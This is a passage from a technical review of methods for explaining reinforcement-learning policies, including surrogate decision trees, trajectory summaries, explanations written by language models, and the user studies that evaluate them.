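Both queries describe ordinary situations, since a cart returning to the centre from the right has to move left. With other pairs of variables, the trees may disagree only in states that could never occur, and then the answer matters less. An investigator who has only the log can search it for rows where the trees disagree. If there are none, the investigator should report both trees.

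### Identical behaviour on one task

The *Rashomon effect*, named after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, is the existence of several different but equally good models. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) credits Leo Breiman with bringing the term into machine learning in 2001, and attributes the effect to information about the world that is missing from the data. In the cart-pole log, the missing information is what the policy does when position and velocity have different signs.

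The same thing can happen to networks, even when their behaviour matches exactly. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks to copy an optimal policy for a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs before it runs out of fuel. The networks differed only in their random starting weights. A verification program then worked out every state each network could reach in this task. Of the 100 networks, 82 could reach the same states and took the same actions in them.

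To see which inputs these networks relied on, Gross and colleagues measured how strongly a small change in each input would affect the output. Fuel ranked above the taxi's horizontal position in some networks and below it in others. But the published rankings are fairly similar, with the same four inputs always in the top four places.

These networks differed more on a harder task. When five of them had to complete seven jobs instead of five, their chances of success were 100%, 94%, 18%, 0% and 0%. A surrogate that matched one of them in every state of the five-job task would match all five networks equally well, so an investigator couldn't use it to predict which ones would fail with seven jobs.

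### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that surrogates misstate the models they are meant to explain. A completely faithful surrogate would make the original unnecessary, so if the original is still needed, the surrogate must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong 10% of the time and readers can't tell when, they can't trust any single explanation.

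Someone who can query the policy can partly answer this question. To explain an action in a given state, they can query the policy in that state and discard the surrogate's explanation if its action differs from the policy's. Someone with only a log can make this check only for recorded states.

Rudin's more important point is that a surrogate may use completely different features from the original model, even when the two agree almost everywhere. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's predictions, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race correlates with age and criminal history, which such tools commonly use, and COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so a linear model could assign to race part of an effect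 that comes from age. Rudin concludes that ProPublica's model summarised what COMPAS predicts but is not evidence of how COMPAS makes those predictions.

The power-grid tree is an example of this in control. Dmitruka and Freivalds estimated how much each policy relies on an input by shuffling that input's values across states. The network relied most on how heavily one particular power line was loaded. The tree relied most on which of a substation's busbars (connection points) one element was attached to. Correlated inputs can distort such estimates, as the researchers acknowledge, but the tree's first split also uses that busbar assignment. An operator who used the tree to understand the network would expect the network to react to the grid's wiring, when it mostly reacts to load.

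The researchers reply that this difference isn't necessarily a flaw. Operators think about switching in terms of which element is on which busbar, so they may find the tree easier to check. That is a good argument for putting the tree in charge, and Rudin would probably agree, since the paper's main advice is to use readable models in the first place. But it is a weak argument for treating the tree as an explanation of the network, and Rudin's advice doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a network that is already running.

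### What a surrogate is good for anyway

A better reply to Rudin is that some uses of a surrogate, such as prediction, don't require it to compute its outputs the way the policy does. In the drone study by Farooq and Iqbal, the networks received raw observations such as positions and velocities, while the trees tested 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target. The trees therefore can't mirror the networks step by step, but Farooq and Iqbal still used them to compute the probabilities behind 18 requirements on safety, task completion and cooperation. The simulations that confirmed the original networks' low collision rate also confirmed the other safety figures to within 0.6 percentage points.

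Predictions like these hold for the conditions in which the surrogate was tested. In the drifting-cart example, the position tree predicts the policy's actions as well as the velocity tree does, as long as position and velocity move together. If the position sensor fails and always reads zero, a policy that uses only velocity will act as before, but the position tree will predict a push to the right in every state. To predict the effect of a change like this, an investigator has to know which inputs the policy responds to.

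An imperfect surrogate can also help with debugging, because researchers can treat a suspicious rule as a hypothesis to test on the policy. In the 2017 cart-pole tree, the researchers saw signs that the policy treated left and right differently, and they then confirmed this in the policy itself. If the tree had been wrong, they would have lost only the time it took to check. ProPublica, as Rudin describes it, made its accusation without such a check.

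If a policy has a definite list of inputs and can be queried, an investigator can test much of what is disputed about its reasons by changing one input at a time. Queries don't reveal how the network computes its outputs, because two networks could give the same output for every query and compute it differently. That difference matters to a researcher who wants to know how the network represents the task, but not to an engineer who wants to know how the controller reacts to a bad sensor.

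### An exact answer around one state

One way to avoid a surrogate's errors is to query the policy systematically and report its outputs. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) does this for one action at a time. It needs a starting state and query access, but not a complete recorded run.

The states must consist of separate variables with discrete values. The distance between two states is the number of steps by which their numerical variables differ, plus one for each category that differs, such as a passenger's location. The search then works as follows:

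1. Query the policy in the starting state and note its action.
2. Query all states one step away.
3. Wherever the action is the same, continue to that state's neighbours. Wherever it differs, record the state and stop there.
4. When no states are left to try, report the connected region with the same action, and the nearest states with a different one.

Suppose the policy is the combined rule from the drifting-cart example, and the grid has steps of 0.1 for both variables. At a position of 0.3 and a velocity of 0.1, the policy pushes right. The nearest state where it pushes left is two steps away, at a velocity of −0.1, and finding it takes at most 13 queries. Changing only the position would take seven steps. The explanation is therefore "the policy pushes right here, and would push left if the cart were moving left at 0.1".

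However, the grid determines which states count as near. With position steps of 0.5, moving two steps in position would also change the action, and position would look as important as velocity. The investigator chooses the grid, and the policy's outputs can't correct that choice.

Elashkin and Grumberg tested the method on another taxi task, with 500 states. When the taxi and the passenger were in the same corner, a fully trained network picked the passenger up. The region with this action contained three states, which differed in the passenger's destination. The action correctly changed if the taxi moved one cell or the passenger was elsewhere. On the way to a passenger, the same network drove south in a region of 125 states. A half-trained network drove north, the wrong direction, from the same starting state and changed its action after any single step. A small region can therefore come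 from either a precise policy or an erratic one, and a reader has to look at the states to tell which.

The answers come directly from the policy rather than a fitted model, so they are exact, but only if the policy always gives the same action in the same state. The number of queries depends on the number of variables. On a cart-pole grid with 50 values for each of the four variables, a full search could take up to 6.25 million queries. A shorter version stops at the distance where the first different action appears. If that is five steps away, it needs at most 681 queries. The result is exact only at the grid points, and the policy could behave differently between them. The search can also pass through states that never occur in practice.

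### A bound on lost value

Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, offer a guarantee for a whole tree instead of one state. If V is the best value any controller can achieve from the starting state, such as the highest possible chance of reaching a goal, their tool returns a tree T with

|V(T) − V| ≤ ε,

where the user chooses ε. With ε = 0.01, a tree's chance of reaching the goal is at most one percentage point below the best possible.

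The tool needs a complete model of the environment, with a finite list of states and the probability of every transition. It computes an optimal controller from the model and drops states where the choice of action can't matter, such as those the controller never reaches or where every action is equally good. It then fits a tree to the remaining states and cuts branches. After each change that could exceed the allowed loss, a verification program computes the tree's exact value, and the tool undoes the change if the loss is over the limit.

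In one example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, with a 10% chance of sliding downhill on each move. An exact tree for the optimal controller has 33 nodes. Dropping the irrelevant states reduces it to 21 with no loss of value. Allowing a loss of 0.001 reduces it to five, which amount to "go up to the edge, then right to the edge, then down". Across 38 test problems, many with tens or hundreds of thousands of states, allowing a loss of 0.01 gave a tree of at most 15 nodes in 30 cases.

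The guarantee applies to value from the starting state and doesn't limit how often the tree's actions differ from the optimal controller's. The five-node robot tree sometimes goes up where the optimal controller goes right, which slightly raises the risk of sliding into an obstacle. The tree can also lose a branch that handles a rare emergency if the emergency is so unlikely that losing the branch lowers the value by less than ε.

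More importantly for an auditor, Kinská and colleagues explain a controller that their tool computes, not a network trained by someone else. An investigator with the same kind of model and query access to the network could compute the network's value and require a tree's value to be within ε of it, but the tree and the network could still take different actions wherever the choice has little effect on the value. One test problem, in which five processes compete for a shared resource, is an extreme case. The older version of the tool produced a tree with 171,373 nodes, while the new one needs a single node because every choice leads to the goal with certainty. A network trained on that problem could consistently favor certain processes over others, and the single-node tree would not show this.

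## Can selected trajectories or a written summary explain the policy instead?

The simplest alternative to a surrogate is to let people watch recordings of the policy at work. A recording shows the actions the policy actually took, whereas a surrogate can get those actions, or the reasons for them, wrong. A viewer could watch all five short cart-pole runs, but the distillation column's 840-hour test is too long to watch in full, so someone has to choose which parts to show.

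### Clips of the moments with most at stake

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, choose the moments at which a wrong action would cost the most. Their algorithm gives each state s the score

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

where the maximum and minimum run over the actions and Q is the expected future reward, as before. For a policy that always takes its highest-valued action, this is the same number as VIPER's weight, so the two cart-pole states used to illustrate VIPER again score 1 and 117. HIGHLIGHTS uses the number to decide which states a person should see.

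A single frame would mean little to a viewer, so the algorithm cuts a clip around each chosen state. In tests on a version of Pac-Man, it ran the policy for 50 games and kept five high-scoring states. Each clip lasted 40 steps, ten of them after the chosen state.

If the most critical moments are all similar, the clips will be repetitive. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces the old state only if the new one scores higher. A moderately critical state therefore stays in the summary unless a similar state scores higher.

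An ordinary log doesn't contain Q-values, though an investigator with the stored network can often compute them for recorded states. A more serious problem is that the values are the network's own estimates. If a network hasn't learned that ghosts are dangerous, it will give similar values to running towards a ghost and running away. The algorithm will then leave out the clip that would reveal the fault. Amir and Amir also point out that the score may not make sense when there are many actions. There is usually some terrible action the policy would never take, so almost every state looks important.

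*Know your Trajectory* (Clifford F, Jay and colleagues, 2025) ranks whole runs instead of moments. Ranking runs by their average Q-value gap worked badly on the moon-landing task. The top five runs all lasted until the 1,000-step limit and earned 117 points on average. The researchers then multiplied the gap in each state by a measure of how close the lander was to its goal. With this change, the top five runs averaged 207 points and 319 steps, which indicates successful landings.

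The runs in this test came from different stages of training, so they included both good and bad ones. The researchers acknowledge that a fully trained policy's runs are nearly identical in quality and that ranking them explains less. A ranking that favours successful runs is also less useful to auditors, who often need to see failures.

Their next step could be more useful to someone with a simulator. At each state in the chosen run, they force a different action and let the policy continue from there. On the moon-landing task, every run changed this way earned less reward than the original top-ranked run. This shows that the policy's actions were good, but not which inputs led the policy to choose them.

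### Putting the policy in unfamiliar situations

Clips can only show situations that occurred in the recorded runs, and in cart-pole those may not include a badly leaning pole. An investigator with a simulator can start new runs from other states, but has to decide which ones.

REACT, a method from Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searches for starting states whose runs differ from one another. One of its test tasks is a grid on which the policy has to walk to a target square. The search works as follows:

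1. Pick a few random starting squares and write each one as a string of bits.
2. Run the policy from each square and score the run.
3. Make new starting squares by flipping a bit in one string or combining two strings, and score their runs too.
4. Keep the starting squares with the highest scores and return to step 3, usually for 40 rounds.

The score adds two parts. The first is the distance on the grid to the nearest other run, as a share of the greatest possible distance. The second uses the share of squares that the run visits, D, and the average probability that the policy gave to the actions it took, C. It is the smallest value of

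√((D − D′)² + (C − C′)²)

over all the other runs, where D′ and C′ are the other run's figures. Suppose a new run has D = 0.3 and C = 0.6, and the most similar run has D = 0.3 and C = 0.9. The second part is then 0.3. If the first part is 0.2, the total score is 0.5.

Altmann and colleagues include C because runs in which the policy has low certainty may reveal its weaknesses. But the formula only measures difference, so a run with unusually high certainty can score as highly as one with unusually low certainty.

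One measure of REACT's finished set of runs is "fidelity", which is how widely the returns vary, with more weight on longer runs. It doesn't measure whether actions match. If a policy earned the same positive return from every starting square, any set of its runs would score zero, however well the set represented the policy. On the grid, REACT's runs scored higher than runs from random starting squares, using a policy that the researchers had stopped training early so that it would both succeed and fail. On tasks with continuous movement, REACT was most informative for policies early in training.

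A simulator may also accept starting states that the system could never reach. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) avoid this in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* by using a second policy, the explorer, to move the system to a new state. They run the target policy, pause it at a random moment, and let the explorer act for a fixed number of steps. The target policy then resumes, and viewers watch what it does. In cart-pole, the explorer might push the cart right ten times in a row. The recording then shows how the target policy handles a leaning pole, in a state that the real system can certainly reach.

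Ideally, the explorer reaches all parts of the environment equally often, unless the investigator knows which parts matter most. Frost and colleagues could write such an explorer by hand because they used a small grid world. On a harder task, the explorer would have to be trained, and it might miss whole regions.

The clips help predict what the policy will do from a new starting point. The researchers don't expect them to help if the physics changes everywhere, as it would in cart-pole with a much heavier pole. If the physics changes in only a few places, the clips should still show how the policy behaves after the change has pushed it off its usual path.

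### Vivid moments are not typical ones

Suppose a cart-pole policy lets the pole come close to falling once in every 200 steps. Five clips chosen for their high stakes would probably all show such moments, and a viewer could conclude that the policy barely keeps the pole up. If the policy recovers in all five, the viewer might conclude that it always recovers. Five recoveries would be weak evidence of that even if the clips had been chosen at random.

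Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is. A caption could say that similar states made up 0.5% of all steps and occurred in 12 of 50 runs. REACT and the explorer method can't provide these figures from their own runs, because the investigator chose how those runs started. If the policy fails in four of the ten runs that REACT selects, its failure rate in normal use could still be close to zero.

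Randomly chosen clips show situations roughly as often as they occur, but most of the clips will be uneventful. It would make sense to show both random and selected clips and label which are which.

Clips also leave the viewer to work out the rule. In the log of the drifting cart, position and velocity always pointed the same way, so a viewer couldn't tell which one the policy used. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) object in *SySLLM* that clip summaries don't combine what they show into patterns, so viewers have to rely on their own interpretation. A written explanation can state the pattern directly, though it may describe one that doesn't exist.

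### From a tree path to a sentence

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* describes a way to explain one action at a time in plain English:

1. Fit a decision tree to the policy with DAgger.
2. Find the path through the tree for the state in question.
3. Give the path and the action to a language model, along with a description of the task, a note on how to read the path, and a few example explanations.

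The tree is fitted once, and the other two steps are repeated for each new question. In the small cart-pole tree from earlier, one path reads "angular velocity above 0, angle above −3 degrees, push right". A good explanation would be that the policy pushes right because the pole is swinging right and isn't leaning far to the left. If the language model added that the push keeps the cart near the centre, that claim would be made up, because the path doesn't test the cart's position.

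DAgger needs query access and a simulator, although the paper presents the method as needing only observed states and actions. Someone with only a log could fit an ordinary CART tree and then follow steps 2 and 3.

An explanation can be wrong because the tree differs from the policy or because the text misdescribes the tree. If the path is right in 90% of states, the text describes it correctly 90% of the time, and the two errors are independent, 81% of explanations are right on both counts. Querying the policy in the same state can reveal a wrong action, but not a wrong description of the path.

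### What the language model assumes without evidence

The researchers tested the method on a simulated rescue mission in a building with 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Both follow one of three policies. The *search* policy explores every room first, the *rescue* policy deals with rubble and victims as soon as they turn up, and the *fixed* policy ignores both and repeats a set pattern of movements. Because these policies were written by hand, the correct explanation of each action was known. A trained network's behaviour may be harder to put into words, and none of the three policies is a trained network.

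The language model GPT-4 explained the actions given either the tree path, a sample of recorded states and actions, or no data on the policy's behaviour. A human expert judged whether each explanation identified the right strategy, and the table gives the share that did. In the "distant goal" rows, the medic or engineer was still more than one step from its goal. In the "unclear" rows, the search and rescue policies would have taken the same action and differed only at the next step.

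| Policy and situation | Tree path | Recorded steps | No behavioural data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, distant goal | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| Search, goal one step away | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| Search, unclear | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Rescue, distant goal | 70% | 75% | 25% |
| Rescue, goal one step away | 100% | 75% | 90% |
| Rescue, unclear | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Fixed | 80% | 5% | 0% |

The figures for the search and rescue policies come from only 20 explanations each, but the gap between 90% and 40% is too large to be due to chance, since the Wilson intervals (70–97% and 22–61%) don't overlap. The gap between 70% and 75% for the rescue policy is a difference of one explanation.

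The "unclear" rows show that many of the explanations came from GPT-4's prior assumptions. Without any data on the policy's behaviour, GPT-4 identified the rescue policy 70% of the time and never identified the search policy. It tended to describe any behaviour as rescuing, presumably because that is what people in a rescue mission normally do, so it was right when the policy was rescuing. Recorded steps did little to correct this tendency, and only the tree path did so reliably.

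An explanation based on what a sensible policy would do is a problem for an auditor because it is most likely to be wrong when the policy does something odd. Testing such explanations only on well-behaved policies would not reveal this problem.

The tree path was less helpful for details. For the search policy with a distant goal, only 25% of the explanations based on the tree path named the right room. With the goal one step away, 70% did, compared with 95% of the explanations based on recorded steps.

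The researchers also asked GPT-4 to predict the next action from its own explanation. When given the tree path, it was right 95% of the time for the search policy with a distant goal, but only 40% of the time for the rescue policy with the goal one step away. A path contains only the conditions behind the current action, and once that action achieves the goal, those conditions are little help in predicting the next one.

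A correct prediction doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. Given recorded steps from the fixed policy, GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly 65% of the time but identified the right strategy only 5% of the time. It had detected the north-south pattern of movement but not the reason for it.

Explanations based on the tree path also contained far fewer invented facts, or *hallucinations*. GPT-4 sometimes produced more hallucinations with recorded steps than with no data, apparently because its explanations were more cautious without data. The number of hallucinations had no clear relationship with how well GPT-4 predicted the next action, so accurate predictions don't show that an explanation is free of hallucinations.

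A larger, automatic evaluation covered the rescue mission, Pac-Man and a simple navigation task. Another model, GPT-4o, ranked the three kinds of explanation against a correct one generated by a program. Explanations based on the tree path ranked first most often in nearly every comparison. One exception was the correctness of GPT-4's explanations for Pac-Man, where those written without behavioural data ranked first 40% of the time and those based on the tree path 32%.

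The explanations in these tests came from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Starling, all from 2023 or earlier. Current models are much better at reasoning over long records, so recorded steps may now work better than they did here. Even a better model couldn't correct a path on which the tree misrepresents the policy unless it could check the path against the recorded steps.

### A summary of the whole policy

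Admoni and colleagues use a language model to describe the policy as a whole. Their method, SySLLM, doesn't fit a surrogate. In the later version, which Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) present in *From Actions to Words*, it works as follows:

1. Run the policy and turn every observation and action into a short text, such as "facing a locked door, key to the left" and "turn left".
2. Store these texts in order, with the reward and the number of the run.
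3. Give them to a language model with a description of the task, and ask for a concise summary of the policy. If the record is too long, summarise it in parts and then summarise the summaries.
4. Generate several candidate summaries and choose one.

A language model can write a different summary each time, so step 4 selects one from several candidates. A second model turns each candidate into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts get similar lists. SySLLM averages these lists and ranks the candidates by their distance from the average. Candidates close to the average tend to be general, and distant ones tend to contain details specific to a few situations. SySLLM picks one from the middle of the ranking, which in the 2025 version was the fifth closest of ten.

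The researchers tested SySLLM with GPT-4 Turbo, mostly on small grid worlds. In one, the policy has to find a key and unlock a door. The summary of a policy that could see only a few squares described it as moving forward until it meets an obstacle and then turning, keeping to the right-hand wall. The summary of a policy that acted at random correctly described its behaviour as unstructured. This is reassuring after GPT-4's performance on the rescue mission, because a summary based only on the task description would presumably have described the policy as looking for the key.

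Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched a two-minute video of each policy and wrote their own summaries. SySLLM's summaries covered 84% of the points the students made, and the students accepted 84% of the points in SySLLM's summaries. Both figures count partial matches as half. One of SySLLM's summaries claimed that the policy often checks for walls in neighbouring squares, and all three students who judged that summary rejected the claim.

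Five runs each were enough for the two summaries of policies for Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, while the grid-world summaries used 50 each. The Crafter summaries covered 92% of the students' points on average, and the students accepted 90% of the summaries' points. For the grid worlds, the figures were 81% and 82%.

This doesn't show that five runs reveal everything important about a policy. The students saw only two minutes of video, so both they and SySLLM could easily have missed a rare behaviour. One of the Crafter summaries also describes the policy's behaviour as varying little from run to run, which five runs can't establish.

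The students' approval also shows only that a summary fits what an observer sees. Admoni and colleagues compare some claims with performance figures, but this is a weak test. One claim is that a policy turns towards the nearest key or door. They compare this with the policy's 93% success rate and average of 20 steps per run, but a policy that always went to the door first might have similar figures. A better test would count how often the policy turned towards the nearer of the two when it could see both.

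### Turning the text back into rules

Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, do this kind of counting automatically. A user asks a question such as "When will you push right?", and the method answers it as follows:

1. A language model turns the question into a database query, which finds all the recorded steps with that action.
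2. The method replaces each number in those states with a level, such as "low" or "high".
3. It groups similar states, drops rare combinations, and keeps the features whose level is the same throughout a group.
4. A fixed template turns each group into a condition, such as "angle is high and angular velocity is low".

The language model only interprets the question. The researchers also tried using three models, two from DeepSeek and one from Mistral, to write the answer from the recorded data, but all three left out some of the information.

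Because the answer consists of explicit conditions, the method can convert it back into rules and test them. Suppose the policy pushed right in 30 and left in 20 of the 50 recorded states with a high angle and a low angular velocity. The same condition can then appear in the answers to both "When will you push right?" and "When will you push left?", which would confuse a reader. The rules weight a condition for each action by the share of matching recorded states in which the policy took that action, here 0.6 for right and 0.4 for left. They therefore push right in all 50 states and disagree with the policy in 20. If a state matches no condition, the rules use the nearest one.

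Terra and colleagues report the number of conditions, how many of them appear under more than one action, and the share of states that no condition covers. They also measure the rules' fidelity to the recorded actions and run the rules in the environment to measure their return.

With two levels per feature, the cart-pole rules reproduced 73% of the network's actions on average. A rule that always pushed the same way would match about half of them, since a policy that balances the pole has to push left and right about equally often. When the rules controlled the cart, their average return was only 17% of the highest in the experiments. An older method, Autonomous Policy Explanation, produced no text for cart-pole because every combination of high and low values occurred with the action being explained.

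The mountain-car rules, with five levels per feature and about 16 conditions, did better. They reproduced 92% of the actions and reached the hilltop in at least some runs. On an industrial task, adjusting the tilt of mobile-phone antennas, fidelity and return again did not rise together. Rules with six levels reproduced 80% of the network's actions and earned 91% of its return, while simpler rules with two levels reproduced 70% of the actions and earned 98% of the return.

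All these fidelity figures are probably too high for new runs, because the researchers scored the rules on the same roughly 10,000 recorded steps they used to write the text. Scoring the rules on whole runs that weren't used to write the text would solve this. The scores also come from a computer applying the text. A person who reads "angle is high" doesn't know where "high" begins unless the text gives the threshold, and can't easily work out which condition is nearest when none applies.

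An investigator could test a freely written summary in much the same way, by turning each claim into a condition and an expected action and then counting matches in held-out runs. For example, SySLLM's summary for one grid world states that the policy consistently avoids lava. The investigator would find every held-out step with lava directly ahead and count how often the policy moved forward. The summary also describes this behaviour as "demonstrating awareness of environmental hazards". Counting could not confirm or refute that description, because it implies no action beyond avoiding the lava.

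## Do these explanations help people predict the policy?

Researchers need a study with people to find out whether reading an explanation helps someone predict what the policy will do. A computer can count how often a surrogate or a written rule matches the policy's actions, but that count doesn't measure what a reader has learned. Studies with people give their participants quite different tasks.

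Suppose someone has the small cart-pole tree from earlier and sees a state where the pole leans 1 degree to the left and is swinging right. Asking them what the tree does tests whether they can read it, and anyone who follows the path gets the right answer. Asking what the network will do tests whether they understand the policy, and here the tree's answer may be wrong. Asking how much they trust the explanation measures their opinion, which they can give without understanding the tree or the network.

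People who read an explanation correctly can still mispredict the policy where the explanation is wrong. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, a decision tree agrees with it in 90 of 100 states, and readers follow the tree correctly 95% of the time. They will predict the policy correctly in about 86 states. If they would have guessed right in 70 states without the tree, they gain 16 overall. But in the ten states where the tree is wrong, they will get less than one right on average instead of about seven, and an auditor may care most about those ten.

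### Following a tree to its answer

In their 2017 study, Bastani and colleagues tested 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. The students answered questions about several surrogates and could skip any question that took more than a minute or two.

Five of the questions were about a model that predicts diabetes risk. Each student saw a 31-node tree, extracted with extra queries to the model, and a nine-line rule list, which is a chain of if-then lines where the first line that applies gives the prediction. The students answered more accurately with the tree (p = 0.02), although it was much larger.

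The list's order caused some of the difficulty. Its third line assigns a low risk to patients who take a certain arthritis drug, so the later lines don't apply to them. Only 65% of the students worked this out, while 91% correctly answered the corresponding question about the tree. The researchers had to adapt each question to each model, so part of that gap may come from differences between the questions.

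For cart-pole, the students compared a 15-node tree with a decision set, which in this study worked like a rule list. In one question, the pole angle was 0.2, the cart velocity 0.5 and the cart position 0.3. The set has one rule that pushes left at that velocity and another that pushes right at that position, but the velocity rule comes first, so the answer is left. Two other questions asked whether the action depends on the cart's position and whether the rules treat left and right symmetrically. The difference in accuracy between the tree and the set was not statistically significant.

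All these questions test whether students can read the model they are shown, and the instructions told the students that the answers depended only on that model's structure. Bastani and colleagues themselves checked whether the surrogates' answers also held for the original models. The tree's answers held for all four diabetes questions they could check, and the rule list's held for three of the four. Both cart-pole surrogates gave the right answer to all three questions.

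So a student who read the cart-pole tree correctly also learned something true about the policy. But a few questions, most of them about general patterns, provide little evidence about individual states. Even a 31-node cart-pole tree from the same researchers differed from its policy in about 13% of held-out states.

*ReShap* tested whether 50 participants could read a decision tree. They received feature values from *Ms. Pac-Man* and used a tree fitted to the network's recorded choices to name an action. An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree, even if the network would have acted differently. An appendix charts the answers, response times and trust ratings but doesn't state an overall accuracy. Even a perfect score would mostly show that people can compare unnamed features with thresholds.

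It is also unclear which tree the participants used. The paper refers to its printed tree, which tests feature 13 first. But the four questions they answered give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands. Those values fit the tree from the 2025 version of the method, which compared feature 12 with a much larger threshold. If the participants saw that tree, their answers and trust ratings don't apply to the surrogate whose performance the 2026 paper reports.

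The printed trees do help with prediction in one way, by showing at each leaf how many recorded states reached it and how often the network took the leaf's action there. At one leaf, the network took action 7 in 75,899 of 76,141 states. Someone who follows the tree to this leaf can expect the network to take action 7, at least in states like the recorded ones. If the share were only 60%, they would know to trust the prediction less.

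### Predicting the next move

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* tests more directly whether people understand the policy. Its 29 participants, mostly university students, watched an animation of the medic or engineer in the simulated rescue mission without knowing which strategy it was following. They predicted its next move, read an explanation, marked anything in it that seemed false or illogical, and predicted again.

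The explanation came from one of four sources:

- a language model that had the path through a decision tree
- a language model that had a sample of recorded states and actions
- a template that simply listed the conditions on the path
- a human expert

Participants predicted more accurately with the tree-path explanations than with explanations from recorded steps, the plain list, or no explanation. The improvement over no explanation is large, but its size is uncertain because the paper gives two different figures. The odds ratio is 4.0 in the main text and 14.2 in the appendix, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. For someone who would be right half the time without an explanation, a ratio of 4.0 means being right 80% of the time, and 14.2 means 93%.

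In both versions, people predicted the policy best with tree-path explanations, less well with no explanation, and worst with explanations from recorded steps. This suggests that the explanations from recorded steps didn't help and may have misled people. One reason could be GPT-4's tendency to assume that the agent was rescuing victims.

The researchers found no significant difference between the tree-path explanations and the expert's, but the comparison was small. One kind of explanation led to a correct prediction and the other to a wrong one in only 16 cases. The reported p-value corresponds to a split of 10 to 6, and even a 12 to 4 split would not have been significant. The two kinds may be equally helpful, but this study can't show that.

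The system produces an explanation only when the tree's action matches the policy's. The trees matched in 83% to 100% of states, depending on the strategy and the agent, and the study left out the other states, where the tree would mislead a reader. This is a sensible safeguard for anyone who can look up the policy's action, but it means the results cover only explanations that have already been checked against the policy.

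The task also suits written explanations. A reader who learns from the text that the engineer is moving east to clear rubble two rooms away can reasonably guess that it will move east again. Written explanations may suit a cart-pole network less well, because it has no destination to describe and its next push may depend on a small change in the pole's angle.

### Noticing false statements

Participants' marks were not significantly related to which statements were actually false (p = 0.609), and the researchers conclude that people can't reliably detect when a language model makes things up. They report the result as an odds ratio rather than as the share of false statements that participants missed. The ratio is 1.6, where 1 would mean that the marks were no better than chance. Its approximate 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 10, so the data are consistent with anything from no ability to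 detect false statements to considerable ability.

Relying on readers to catch errors would still be unwise, because a false claim about the agent's purpose can fit both the text and the short animation they see. Someone with the tree can check whether the path contains the condition the text mentions, regardless of how plausible the text sounds.

### What people prefer

The same study asked participants which of two explanations helped them more. Their preferences often differed from the results of the prediction task.

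| Tree-path explanation compared with | Predictions | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation from recorded steps | Better with the tree path | No clear difference |
| Plain list of conditions | Better with the tree path | Tree-path explanation |
| Human expert's explanation | No clear difference | Expert's explanation |

In interviews, some participants admitted that an explanation from recorded steps didn't fit the agent's strategy, but they liked it as much or more because it could be valid for some other policy. This is a serious problem for any study that only collects ratings, because a plausible explanation of the wrong policy can score well.

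Admoni and colleagues ran a larger study of SySLLM, their method for summarising a whole policy in words. They recruited 192 participants online and used three policies for a game about unlocking a door. One policy was goal-directed, one could see only nearby squares, and one acted at random.

Each participant watched a two-minute video of one policy, then rated a written SySLLM summary and a set of HIGHLIGHTS clips. 75.5% said the summary better reflected the policy. One participant commented that the agent seemed to turn at random corners and that the summary explained why. We can't tell from the rating whether that reason was correct.

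In the second part of the study, which had right answers, participants saw either written summaries or clips and matched each one to one of three short videos. Both groups did better than chance, with no significant difference between them. For the short-sighted policy, participants who read the summary were more confident but not significantly more accurate. That added confidence isn't clearly a benefit, particularly for someone deciding whether to leave a controller running.

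Matching is also easier than predicting, because a participant can tell a random policy from a goal-directed one without knowing what either will do next. Pausing each video and asking participants for the next move would have been a harder test of the summaries.

Ratings are more informative when people first learn how accurate their answers were. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 participants learned their accuracy before they rated two kinds of policy summary, so their ratings could at least reflect whether a summary had led them to the right answers. In *ReShap*, by contrast, a trust rating after four questions about the tree can't show whether people know when to distrust the tree.

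### Measuring a policy as a program

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers also look for measures that a computer can calculate. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) uses a policy's size in bytes to represent the effort of reading all of it, and its running time per step to represent the effort of working out one action.

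To compare different kinds of policy fairly, the researchers first translated each one into plain Python with every operation written out. Otherwise, a tree and a small network might each appear as a single call to a software library, hiding their operations. When the researchers skipped the translation, policies of the same kind got almost the same scores even if one had many more parameters.

For mountain car, one of their programs computes three scores from the position x and velocity v:

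- **left:** 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
- **no push:** −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63
- **right:** −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

The program chooses the action with the highest score. At x = −0.5 and v = 0.02, the scores are about −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it pushes right. A reader has to work through all three formulas to predict each action.

A tree is different because a reader follows only one path to find each action. A full tree with six levels has 63 questions, but the reader answers only six. A seventh level adds one question to each path and brings the total to 127. Kohler and colleagues tested trees with 4 to 128 nodes and found them easier than neural networks when measured by running time. When measured by size, a network could be easier than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

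The gap between the two measures is very large in large trees. The 9,757-node tree for the simulated running robot has 4,878 questions, but a path would have only about 13 if the tree were balanced. At five seconds per question, someone could trace one action in about a minute, but reading the whole tree would take almost seven hours. The drone trees, with about 1,800 questions each, have the same problem. One path explains one action, but finding out whether the policy ever depends on a certain input requires searching the entire tree. In the participant studies above, people were asked such general questions about trees with at most 31 nodes.

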